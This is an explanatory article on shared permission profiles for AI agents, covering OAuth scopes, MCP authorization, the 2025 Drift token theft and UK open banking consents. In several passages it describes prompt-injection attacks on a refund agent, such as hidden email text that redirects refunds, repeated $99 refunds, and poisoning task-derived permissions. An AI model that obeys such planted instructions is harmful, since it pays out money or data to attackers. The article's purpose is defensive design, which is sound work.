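# Standardized industry permission profiles for deployed AI agents

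## What a permission profile is

A permission profile is a written or machine-readable statement of which actions an AI agent may take, which data and systems it may use, what limits apply, and when a person must approve an action. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools to take actions, such as reading a record or sending a payment. The deployer is the organization that puts the agent to work and grants it access.

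A deployer can write a private profile for its own agents. Under a standardized industry profile, many firms in one sector (such as banks, hospitals or customer service departments) would adopt the same baseline profile or set of safeguards and then adapt it. Standardized profiles are usually compared to two older arrangements: OAuth, the protocol that apps use to request access to things like a person's calendar, and PCI DSS, the security standard that the card industry imposes on firms that handle card data.

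### How an agent acts, and what bounds the damage

A language model by itself only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how it becomes an agent. Developers show the model a list of tools, and the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. The host, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request and returns the result, which the model may use to decide what to request next.

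For example, an online retailer might use an AI customer service agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived broken, the model requests the order record, reads it, and then requests a $38 refund. A payment system, not the model, moves the money, and a program in front of that system can check the request before the refund is paid.

Permissions take effect at that check. Whatever goes wrong inside the model, the direct loss cannot exceed what the surrounding systems allow. The payments company Stripe offers customers two types of key for their software. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that a thief can do anything in the account with a leaked full key, but only what the key allows with a restricted one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together,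 makes the same point about agents, whose privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

Plain error is one source of that risk. For example, a customer wants to return two glasses out of six, and the agent refunds all six. The other source is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in something the agent reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. For the refund agent, the hidden text could be in a complaint email. David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate the problem, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no internal boundary between instructions and data. It is therefore sensible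 to plan as if a successful attacker controls the agent's tools directly, and to rely on conventional programs to limit what those tools will do. Models have improved a good deal since that warning in December 2025, but in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that even the most robust model they tested, with outside defences switched off, resisted the strongest automated attacker in only 66% of scenarios.

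All this makes it more important to follow least privilege, an old rule that a person or program should get only the access its task needs. Microsoft warns developers in a guide to its Foundry platform that a prompt is not an authorization boundary. An agent instructed not to issue refunds over $100 may still try to issue one, so the payment system has to enforce the limit. Microsoft also advises developers to give the model a narrow tool, such as one that creates a refund request, instead of a general one that can run any database command.

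### The parts of a profile

The refund agent's profile might look like this. All names and figures are illustrative.

| Part | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its own credential, which no other agent uses; the head of customer service is the named owner |
| Data | Orders and payments of the customer in the current conversation, for the past 12 months; no card numbers |
| Actions | Read an order; refund to the original payment method; message the customer. Nothing else |
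| Limit on amount | $100 per refund without approval, $500 with approval, nothing above $500 |
| Limit on frequency | One refund per order; without approval, 40 refunds and $2,000 in total per day |
| Approval point | A supervisor decides on every refund over $100 |
| Expiry | Access token lasts 30 minutes; the profile lapses after 90 days unless the owner renews it |
| Logging | Agent, customer, order, amount, rule applied, decision, approver, time |

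Identity comes first in the profile because every other entry depends on it. NIST, the US standards institute, holds that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the user or system that operates them. If five agents share one password, the retailer cannot tell which one issued a refund or shut one off without stopping the rest.

The entries for data and actions are harder to get right than they look. Microsoft warns in its guidance on agent identity that permissions which seem reasonable one at a time can add up to something nobody approved. Suppose the retailer later lets the refund agent update customers' payment details to save staff time. Updates and refunds are both routine, but together they let an attacker redirect a refund and then trigger it.

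A permission profile needs to limit both the amount and the frequency of an agent's actions. If the agent may issue at most *n* refunds a day without approval, each of at most *a* dollars, the most it can refund that day without approval is *n* × *a*. Here that is 40 × $100, or $4,000, which the separate cap on the daily total cuts to $2,000. Without any limit on frequency or total, an attacker in control of the agent could stay under the $100 ceiling and still take large sums by requesting $99 repeatedly. Firms can already buy payment cards for agents that cap spending per transaction or over a rolling period, as Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes. Surapani and colleagues nonetheless count the lack of limits on the cumulative effect of many calls among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

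An approval point is an action the agent may take only after a person agrees. It is also the part most exposed to human habit. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026)

 points to approval fatigue, where people click yes because they have clicked yes all day, and to users' tendency to grant more access than a program needs.

Expiry limits how long a mistake or a stolen credential can do harm. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and a quarterly review of what each agent can reach. Logging determines how many days the retailer loses $2,000 before somebody notices. The log has to show each tool call and whose authority it ran under, so a record of the agent's replies to customers is not enough.

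### Three requests

The refund request for the broken kettle passes. The checking program confirms that the credential belongs to the refund agent, that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation, that the $38 refund is under the $100 limit, that nobody has already refunded the order, and that the refund keeps the day's totals within their limits. The payment system then sends the money, and the refund is logged.

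Now a customer returns a $240 coffee machine. The action is on the list, but the amount is over $100, so the program holds the request and notifies a supervisor. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes a working version of this step. The agent's software receives an error message saying that the action needs approval, and Stripe sends a request to the designated reviewer. The refund completes automatically if the reviewer approves it, and nothing changes if the reviewer declines. Requests expire after 14 days without approval.

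The last request starts with an email whose hidden text instructs the agent to refund an old order to a different bank account. The model follows the instruction and submits the request. The program rejects it because the profile does not list refunds to another account, so stopping the refund does not depend on an alert supervisor. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar design, which keeps the rules on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach and, by default, denies any tool that the policy does not list. Its call limits count only allowed calls, so an attacker cannot use up the day's allowance with rejected calls and leave honest customers waiting.

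If the hidden text had instead asked for a $95 refund on the sender's own order, for goods that arrived in perfect condition, every check would have passed. A profile caps the loss from a deceived agent but does not detect the deception.

### Four things a standard can fix

"Standardize the profile" could mean any of four things, and they come apart easily.

A standard can fix the names of permissions, so that "create refund" covers the same action at every retailer. At present, firms often make up their own names. Stripe's *API permissions reference*, for example, matches each request that software can make to a permission that Stripe has named. A standard can also fix a profile's format, including which fields it has, their order, and what file they go in, but two retailers using the same format could still set opposite rules.

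Separately, a standard could set default limits, such as the $100 limit itself or the rule that a supervisor must see anything larger. Stripe sets a default for its own customers by requiring approval for refunds created with an agent's key, and the customer may change or delete that rule. Finally, a standard can specify the safeguards around the agent, such as how the firm stores credentials, what it logs, how it tests the agent and how fast it can switch the agent off. Meeting all of these requirements would not prevent a retailer from letting its agent refund $10,000 at a time.

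In OAuth, software uses a service by presenting an access token, a digital credential that carries named permissions called scopes. The protocol fixes how software asks for scopes and leaves their names to each service, or to a sector that agrees on them. Scopes are poorly suited to expressing amounts. Auth0's *Why AI agents need their own permission model* contrasts the scope "billing:write", which gives only a category and a verb, with what a manager decides, for instance that the support agent may issue courtesy refunds up to $50. Auth0, which sells login and authorization software, advises against writing such rules into scopes because that would require too many scopes, and puts the $50 limit in a separate policy.

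PCI DSS mostly covers how firms should protect card data. It does not list the purchases or refunds that a program may make.

People who want "OAuth for agents" want a common vocabulary, which a firm could use to grant an agent everything, while those who want "PCI for agents" want common duties of care, which specify little about what the agent is for. Neither comparison provides a default limit such as $100, although many readers probably picture one when they hear of a baseline profile for refund agents.

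### A minimum of protection is a maximum of permission

A baseline permission profile requires a minimum level of protection by limiting what an agent may do. A firm may restrict its agent further, but it may not permit anything the baseline doesn't allow. If a retail baseline caps refunds made without approval at $100, a shop that allows $50 complies and a shop that allows $300 does not. AWS uses the same idea in its permission boundaries, each of which sets a "maximum permission ceiling" that still applies if somebody later loosens the agent's own policy.

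Logging and approval requirements are minimums, as is usual for a baseline, since a firm may always log more or ask a person more often. A single profile therefore contains both minimums and maximums, and the word "baseline" makes them easy to confuse. A shop whose typical order is $20 might set its agent's spending limit at $100 because that is the figure in the standard. It would comply fully, but its agent could spend five times what the usual task needs.

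### The case for sharing profiles, and the case against

Sharing permission profiles across the industry could make agents easier to review. Without shared profiles, a hospital or bank that buys an agent has to work out what each requested permission means in that vendor's terms, then do it again for the next vendor. With common names and a common format, the reviewer could start from the baseline and read only the differences. Buyers could also compare products. They could see, for example, that one refund agent works within the standard limits while a rival needs write access to all billing records, and ask why.

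Protecting firms that lack expertise seems the strongest argument for standard permission profiles, because without a shared limit these firms often have no considered limit at all. In Microsoft's account, a team gives an agent a broad role to get a pilot running, adds access as the work grows, and never goes back to trim it. Fine-grained permission control remains uncommon in current agents. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. A small shop whose owner has never heard of prompt injection would benefit a good deal from a sensible default that someone else had thought through.

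The variety of tasks is an argument against shared profiles. A $100 limit that is generous for a bookshop would be useless for an airline. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that firms rarely achieve least privilege in practice, partly because general-purpose agents take on such mixed work that any estimate of the authority a task needs can come out too narrow or too broad. A sector-wide estimate has to cover far more tasks than a firm's own. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) goes further. Security engineers have considered task-by-task permissions the ideal since Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975, and firms settled for permissions by job role only because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the permissions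 each time. If this holds up outside the evaluation, a fixed profile preserves a compromise that agents no longer need. A defender of shared profiles can fairly answer that the task-by-task permissions could still sit under a common ceiling, but the ceiling would then matter less.

Limits also go out of date, and tests of prompt injection show how quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition against 13 models from 2025, in which between 0.5% and 8.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. By July 2026, Anthropic had reported that attacks on its Opus 5 model failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In November, Kurakin and colleagues showed how much a stronger attacker could still achieve. The three tests measure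 different things and do not show a trend, but a committee that had based a refund limit on any one of them would have had reason to reconsider it within months. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise deployers to widen an agent's access in stages as they learn how it behaves, and to reduce it after failures. A limit fixed for a whole sector cannot be adjusted to each firm's experience in this way.

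The remaining objection is that publishing a profile can give a common habit the authority of a standard. Suppose a committee picks a $100 limit because every member already allows that much. Once the limit is published as the industry standard, a manager who would have chosen $25 has to explain to colleagues why their agent should be more restricted than everyone else's.

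## OAuth scopes and the 2025 Drift breach

OAuth let firms grant software limited access to their accounts long before AI agents used it. Hardt (2012) set out the core protocol in *OAuth 2.0* for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A later IETF draft, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), gives the example of a person who wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. Sharing the password would give the service access to the whole account. With OAuth, the person signs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service its own credential. When a firm connects an AI agent to its accounts, the agent has the same role as the printing service.

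### A grant, step by step

Suppose the retailer buys its refund agent from a vendor, and the agent needs access to the retailer's account at an order management service.

1. The agent's software sends the retailer's administrator to an authorization server, which issues tokens for the order service. The request identifies the software, the service it wants to reach, and the scopes it wants, here "orders:read" and "refunds:create".
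2. The administrator signs in at that server, sees the two scopes on a consent screen and approves them. The vendor never learns the administrator's password.
3. The server sends back a one-time code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token. The software may also get a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can trade for new access tokens as the old ones expire.
4. The software attaches the access token to every call it makes to the order service.
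5. The order service checks each call. It rejects an expired token, and it refuses any call that needs a scope the token lacks.
6. When the retailer stops using the agent, the software can tell the authorization server that it no longer needs the token. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, standardized this message. The server then cancels the token and, where applicable, others from the same grant.

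None of these steps involves the AI model. The order service receives a token and a request, and it has no way to check whether the request came from a model doing its job or one that an attacker has deceived. An ordinary OAuth token is also a bearer token, so it works for whoever presents it.

### Each service names its own scopes

The order service made up the name "refunds:create". Another service might call its version "payments:write" and include the power to change where the money goes. Some scopes also contain others, so a token with one broad scope can carry more power than one with five narrow ones. If one refund agent requests two scopes and another requests five, a buyer learns very little from those counts about which agent is more dangerous.

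A sector can agree on scope names, as health record systems and UK banks have done. But a scope describes access to a service, and a buyer wants to know about the agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists the lack of any mapping between OAuth scopes and agents' capabilities as one of the protocol's gaps.

### What a scope leaves out

Even if every order service agreed on "refunds:create", the retailer's actual rules would need information that the scope does not carry.

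| Rule the retailer wants | What the checking program must know |
|---|---|
| At most $100 per refund without approval | The amount in the request |
| At most $2,000 a day without approval | Every such refund already paid that day |
| Refunds only for faulty or returned goods | Why the agent is paying |
| Confirm the return before refunding it | What the agent did earlier |
| A warehouse agent may check the return but not pay for it | Which agent is calling, and who gave it authority |

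A service can apply only the $100 rule by looking at the request alone. Checking the daily total or the order of actions requires a record of earlier calls. Purpose is even harder to check, because the service can record the reason an agent gives but can't observe the real one. It would have to check a substitute, such as whether the warehouse scanned a return label.

The warehouse rule exposes a different weakness. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover of authority well, such as the one from the retailer to its refund agent, but cannot adequately follow a chain of agents. If the refund agent lends its token to the warehouse agent, that agent can pay refunds too, and the log will attribute them to the refund agent. Many firms cannot trace even the first handover. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities,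 while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

### Finer requests and narrower tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, is the most developed remedy for the inability of scopes to specify amounts. It replaces the single word of a scope with a structured description. Its main example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A", including the merchant's account number. The person giving consent sees these details, and the authorization server and the payment service enforce them together. The authorization server must refuse any request that contains a field it does not recognize, so a misspelled limit produces an error instead of a token without the limit.

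The format has five common fields, including one for actions and one for types of data. A description covers every combination of the values it lists, so one that lists two actions (read and write) and two types of data (contacts and photos) covers all four combinations. Software that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate descriptions. If a careless vendor wrote one description for the refund agent that listed "read" and "change" for both orders and payment details, the agent could change a customer's payment details, even if the vendor only meant it to read them.

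With rich requests, each service still defines its own types and fields, and Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for comparing two arbitrary requests to see which is broader. But they recommend that an interface used across many servers identify its types by a web address that its designer controls. So a retail association could publish one refund type, with fields for the maximum amount per refund and per day, and every order service could adopt it. This is probably the most direct way to use OAuth for a shared baseline with numerical limits. Card payments need something similar for standing permission to spend, and signed mandates are meant to provide it.

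A field for the daily total would still need a program that keeps count. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys research on such programs. One system, Bounded Agents, tracks an agent's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions, but its guarantee assumes that it handles requests one at a time. In a busy shop, two requests for $60 might arrive together when the agent has already refunded $1,940 of its $2,000 daily limit. If the program checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to exactly $2,000, and the agent pays out $2,060. A related problem arises when a payment system fails to confirm a refund, because the agent may send it again without knowing whether the first one went through. Other systems in the survey check the order of calls, but only for calls that pass through them.

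Researchers propose that agents pass authority to each other through tokens that a holder can narrow but never widen. The refund agent could give the warehouse agent a token that reads one order and expires in ten minutes. The warehouse agent could pass a narrower token to a third agent, and cryptography would prevent it from granting more access than it received. Withdrawing authority gets complicated when two agents share a helper. VERA, another system in the survey, lets the helper keep its access as long as one independent line of authority to it remains.

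Finally, software can choose the permissions for each task. The MiniScope system selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. The survey also covers work by El Helou and colleagues, who issue tokens whose scopes match the meaning of the task description. Zhou and Zhang note that the selection may itself depend on a model. In that case, an attacker could influence which permissions the agent gets by writing a customer email that becomes part of the task description. The Conseca system derives its rules only from material designated as trusted.

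### The Model Context Protocol in July 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method for connecting agents to tools and data, is the most plausible source today of a shared set of permissions for agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase during the year.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released on 28 July, defines no shared scope names or default limits. Authorization is optional. A tool server that supports it and works over the web should use OAuth 2.1, while a tool running on the agent's own machine takes its credentials from that machine's settings. Where authorization is used, the agent's software must state which server it wants a token for, and each server must reject tokens issued for any other server and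 must not pass them along. A badly run calendar tool therefore cannot use the agent's calendar token to access the agent's bank.

The rules about scopes give server developers more discretion. A server should tell the agent's software which scopes an operation needs, and the software must accept those scopes as the ones required for that operation. If the server names none, the software should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic functions, so least privilege depends on whether the developer kept to that minimum.

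An agent often discovers partway through a task that it needs more access, and MCP provides a "step-up" procedure for this. The refund agent might start with "orders:read". When it tries to pay a refund, the server rejects the request and returns the missing scope, "refunds:create", so the agent's software requests a new token with both scopes. If the customer later asks to update payment details, the software requests a third scope along with the first two. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time across several systems and need more privileges as new information arrives. Keeping the earlier scopes is convenient because the agent would otherwise lose the ability to read orders when it gained the ability to refund them.

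But the step-up procedure only adds permissions. By the end of the conversation, the agent has the dangerous pair described earlier, permission to change payment details and to issue refunds, even if the administrator had to consent to each addition. OAuth allows software to request a narrower token when it renews one, but the step-up procedure doesn't require it to.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

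Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, answers visitors on companies' websites. Customers connected Drift to other systems, most importantly Salesforce, where many firms keep their sales and support records. Some also connected it to email in Google Workspace. Many of these connections used OAuth tokens, which Salesloft stored in Drift's cloud environment.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posted its security notices, an intruder had access to the company's code repositories between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and stole OAuth tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report for Google that the intruder used the tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The intruder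 queried support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities, then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys, which Google's investigators concluded were the main target. Tokens for Drift's email connection also opened a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active tokens for the Drift application.

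Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. This is best read as a count of organizations exposed, since a stolen token did not always lead to stolen data. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* attribute none of this to a flaw in its core platform, and in a narrow sense the platform did what OAuth requires by honouring valid tokens. The tokens worked without Drift's AI model, so the intruder did not need to deceive it.

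Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a detailed timeline of the breach (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days studying what was there, and copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August. Salesloft revoked the token on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied text and replaced them, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. It does not ask customers to put credentials in support requests, but customers sometimes paste them in when something is broken.

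### Would a shared profile have limited the loss?

A baseline profile for website chat agents would have the same parts as the refund agent's: identity, data, actions, limits, approval, expiry and logging. If the industry had adopted one before the August 2025 breach, some of those parts would have made a large difference and others almost none.

Limits on data would have helped most reliably. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had not connected it to Salesforce, and says this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Larsen and colleagues report that in Google Workspace, the tokens could access only accounts specifically connected to Drift. A baseline might let a chat agent create a support case but not read old ones, which a plain scope can express. The refund agent's narrower rule, that it may read only the records of the customer in the current conversation,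 would have been less reliable, because a thief with the token can claim to be in conversation with anyone. That rule works only if the service can verify the conversation independently.

Limits on frequency would have helped if they covered reading. The refund agent's profile caps refunds made without approval at $2,000 a day but doesn't limit how many orders the agent may look up, so a thief could have copied the retailer's whole order history without issuing a refund. A cap of 500 support cases a day would have limited Cloudflare's intruder to 4,500 cases over the nine calendar days from the first login to the revocation. The cap would need to be close to the agent's normal use. Cloudflare's intruder looked up the platform's own technical limits beforehand, apparently to stay under them and avoid detection.

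Short-lived access tokens would have done little to prevent the thefts. The theft at Cloudflare took three minutes, well within the 30-minute lifetime of the refund agent's token, and the tokens that Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke included refresh tokens, which can produce new access tokens after the old ones expire. The rule that a profile lapses unless its owner renews it looks more useful. Secureworks, which the same Sophos notice covers, had shut down its Drift installation and all the associated connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

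An approval point would have mattered only if the service enforced it. In the same month, Salesforce changed the defaults for its own Agentforce agents to reduce the risk from prompt injection, so that a person must confirm actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. The change seems sensible for that purpose, but it would not have affected a thief who bypassed the agent and presented a token directly to the database. To stop the thief, Salesforce itself would have had to hold a bulk export until the customer approved it.

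The refund agent's profile omits the control with the clearest evidence behind it, which is restricting the network addresses from which a token can be used. Okta, an identity software company, also used Drift, and someone tried a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept the token only from approved addresses. Okta sells related products, so it has an interest in this explanation. Still, this is close to a natural experiment, because the vendor and campaign were the same but the outcome was different where the customer had restricted the token's use.

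Other companies could have used the same restriction. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Salesloft had published Drift's network addresses before the attack and that Salesforce supported limiting access to approved addresses. CyberScoop reports that many firms skip these limits because the setup is manual, often laborious, and requires help from every vendor in the chain. That is a good argument for a shared baseline under which vendors would publish their addresses in a common form and services would apply them by default. The protection would still be incomplete, because requests sent from Drift's own cloud environment, which this intruder had reached, would have come from an approved address. An OAuth extension can also tie a token to a cryptographic key held by the software that requested it, but a thief who can copy the key along with the token defeats that protection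 too.

Logging and a separate identity helped mainly after the theft. The intruder deleted the export job at Cloudflare, but investigators reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. OAuth's central revocation also helped, because Salesloft could cancel its customers' OAuth tokens itself. Customers who had connected Drift with ordinary keys had to find and revoke each one.

No permission profile for Drift would have protected the place where Salesloft stored the tokens. That depends on the vendor's own security, and a baseline for it would consist of duties of care. Okta is promoting one such baseline, IPSIE, through the OpenID Foundation, an industry body. IPSIE includes single sign-on, sharing security alerts between applications, and a standard way to revoke tokens. It would have made the response to the breach faster, but a chat agent could comply with it and still have permission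 to read every support case at a company.

### Fixed limits for open-ended tasks

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, doubt that anyone can say in advance what an agent should be allowed to do, as a shared profile assumes. They argue that agents can come up with actions nobody listed when the token was issued, and can trigger so many kinds of action that listing all the permitted ones is infeasible. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. An agent asked to write a report from confidential records might process them locally or send them to an outside service. These options need different permissions, and the agent may choose between them only after it has seen the records.

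How much this objection matters depends on the agent's job. The refund agent needs to read orders, pay refunds and write to customers, and its owner does not want it to do anything else. The objection is much stronger for an office assistant whose tasks range from answering email to preparing a budget. Ibrahim and Li propose restricting the resources an agent can reach instead of listing its actions, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets, and narrowing those resources each time one agent delegates to another. A shared profile can do the same. Ibrahim and Li have shown that a complete list of actions is impractical, but that is only one kind of fixed limit.

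Defenders of fixed profiles can also accept permissions for each task, with the profile as an outer limit. The agent may then do only what the current task needs and the shared profile allows. For the customer with the broken kettle, that might be one refund of up to $38 on one order. Someone who hijacks that conversation can steal at most $38, whereas the profile alone would have allowed $2,000 in a day without approval. If the hijacker also fools the software that chooses the task's permissions, the profile still limits the loss to $2,000 a day.

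The Drift theft strengthens this reply. In several of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, an intermediary holds the powerful credentials so that the agent never touches them. This protects against a deceived agent, but it also gives thieves a single target, as Drift's cloud environment did. Even if Drift had used only a small part of its access in each conversation, the thief would have got whatever the stored tokens allowed. Only the limits that Salesforce enforces on the token can restrict such a thief, and those have to be set before anyone knows what the next task will be.

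Ibrahim and Li benchmark the time that their task-based permission checks add on large synthetic permission systems. Their results help show whether the delay would be acceptable to a firm, but not whether the permissions are the right ones. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should record both what an agent did and which unauthorized effects remained possible. If an evaluation had recorded only what the agent did, Drift's access to support cases would have looked harmless until August 2025, because nobody had yet misused it.

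The outer limit on an agent's permissions still has to widen as its work gets more varied. For a refund agent or an appointment booker, the limit can stay tight enough to prevent most serious losses. A general office assistant may need access to almost everything the employee can do, in which case nearly all the protection has to come from choosing each task's permissions well. A sector that wants a shared profile would do better to start with agents with one narrow job.

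## Shared consent permissions in UK open banking

Open banking lets an app read a customer's bank account, or pay from it, without learning the customer's banking password. In the UK, the largest banks offer this access through the same named permissions, so a budgeting app requests a customer's transactions from Barclays in the same terms it uses with Nationwide. By contrast, two order management services may each have their own name for a refund. The banks adopted shared names because a regulator ordered them to.

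### The 2017 order

In August 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, concluded after a 21-month investigation that features of the retail banking market harmed competition. Part of its remedy was to give other firms access to customers' account data, with the customers' consent, so that those firms could compare products or build new services. *The Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* required nine banking groups, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Nationwide, to set up a body to write and maintain common standards and publish them free of charge. Open Banking Limited, a company formed in October 2016, fills this role.

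The order lists what the standards must contain, including "standardised permission frameworks", security rules, a system for approving outside firms, and a way for customers to get redress. It does not name the permissions themselves. The nine banks had to open transaction data under these standards from 13 January 2018.

The banks pay for the body in proportion to their UK market share, starting with a budget of £2 million. The CMA's *Draft Explanatory Note* gave each bank a seat on the steering group, alongside five representatives of fintech companies, smaller banks and other interested firms, with voting rights equal to the banks'. Consumers and small businesses each had one representative in the group. Early terms of reference, in the Open Banking Implementation Entity's *IESG Minutes 15 November 2016* (2021), called for consensus among all these groups. An independent trustee chaired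 the steering group and could give the banks binding written directions.

An independent report in 2021 found that the body had not been properly managed and that a lack of corporate governance had contributed directly to this. The CMA's *Agreed Arrangements* (2022) put a board in charge, made up of the trustee and at least two independent directors, and limited the steering group to giving advice. The banks still fund the body and may attend its finance committee, but they can't vote there or set the body's priorities.

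This separation of funding from control matters because the banks had reasons to make access difficult. Customers who can easily compare accounts, or move spare cash to a better savings rate, are worth less to their current bank. If the nine banks had written the standard alone, it might well have required only the access they were already willing to give. The CMA can also ask a court to enforce the order, and anyone who suffers loss because a bank breaches it may sue.

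### What a budgeting app receives

Under the UK standard, the OAuth scope for reading an account is the single word "accounts". The details are in a separate consent record, which the app creates at the bank before the customer approves anything. According to Open Banking Limited's *Account and Transaction API Profile*, the record contains a list of permission codes, an optional expiry date, and the range of dates for which the app may see transactions. The bank must refuse any request that the codes do not cover.

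Apps and banks must also describe the data to customers in the common wording given in Open Banking Limited's *Account Information Services* (2026). These are some of the codes a budgeting app might request.

| Permission code | Wording the customer sees | What the app receives |
|---|---|---|
| ReadAccountsBasic | "Any other name by which you refer to this account" | Currency and nickname of the account |
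| ReadAccountsDetail | "Your account name, number and sort-code" | The same, plus the details that identify the account |
| ReadBalances | "Your account balance" | Balances and any credit line |
| ReadTransactionsBasic | "Your transactions" | Amount, date, status and reference, without the payer or payee |
| ReadTransactionsDetail | "Details of your transactions" | The same, plus the payer or payee |

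Each of the two transaction codes must be combined with ReadTransactionsCredits (money coming in), ReadTransactionsDebits (money going out), or both. The bank rejects a consent that includes a transaction code but neither of these.

Suppose a customer receives a salary of £2,000 and spends £42 at a pharmacy. With the basic transaction code and permission to read both incoming and outgoing transactions, the app can see both amounts, their dates and their references. With the detailed code, it can also see who the employer is and which pharmacy took the £42. An app that sorts spending into groceries, travel and health needs the shop's identity, so basic access is of little use to it. Since it doesn't need the salary, it could follow the principle of least privilege by requesting detailed access to outgoing transactions only.

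The codes still overlap somewhat. Data shared under the detailed transaction code can include the account's balance after each transaction, so an app may learn the balance without requesting ReadBalances. It can also include information about other people, whom Open Banking Limited calls "silent parties". If a friend repays the customer £20, the app may receive the friend's name and account although only the customer gave consent.

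Customers choose which of their accounts to share, but they must accept or reject the list of permissions as a whole. The app's developer therefore decides how much to ask for. Open Banking Limited requires developers to leave out data that is irrelevant to their service, but the bank only shows the customer the request and cannot shorten it. The UK has a common vocabulary for permissions but no baseline profile for each kind of app. A profile for budgeting apps would be short, with ReadAccountsBasic and detailed transactions, limited to outgoing payments from the past 12 months. A reviewer could then quickly see which apps ask for more.

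### A payment consent with limits

The UK standard also covers payments. In a variable recurring payment, the customer approves a set of limits once, and an app can then make payments of different sizes within those limits while the customer is absent. This arrangement is the closest older parallel to a spending limit for an AI agent.

OAuth scopes are too coarse to express an amount, so Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* puts the limits in a consent record at the bank. The access token carries only one broad scope, "payments". Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRP consents* lists the record's fields. Each consent must set a maximum for each payment and at least one maximum for a period, which can be a day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year. The customer can also agree to start and end dates.

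The figures below come from an example in Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, with a limit of £100 per payment and £1,000 per calendar month. Suppose the budgeting app uses such a consent to move spare money into the customer's savings account, and the customer approves it on 16 June. Because the consent starts partway through the month, the bank reduces the first month's limit in proportion to the days that remain:

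£1,000 × 15/30 = £500

| Date | App requests | Month's total if paid | Bank's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | £100 | £100 | Pays |
| 18 June | £140 | £240 | Refuses, because the payment is over £100 |
| 19, 20 and 21 June | £100 each day | £400 | Pays all three |
| 24 June | £80 | £480 | Pays |
| 27 June | £50 | £530 | Refuses, because the total would pass £500 |
| 28 June | £20 | £500 | Pays |
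| 1 July | £100 | £100 | Pays, with a new limit of £1,000 for July |

The two refused payments do not count towards the total. A refund does not restore the allowance, so if the savings provider returned £100 on 29 June, the app still could not make another payment that month.

The app must not submit a payment outside the limits, and the bank must not execute one. The bank's duty is the important one for an agent, because the bank keeps its own count, which the agent cannot change.

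The standard fields limit the amount paid but not the number of payments. A hijacked app could make ten payments of £100 within minutes and reach the monthly limit. Adding a limit of £200 a day would spread the same loss over five days and give the customer time to notice. One consent can hold up to six period limits, each for a different length of period, and every bank must support all six. Open Banking Limited explains that if each bank could choose how many to support, app developers would have to design for the least capable bank, and the lowest number would become the industry standard.

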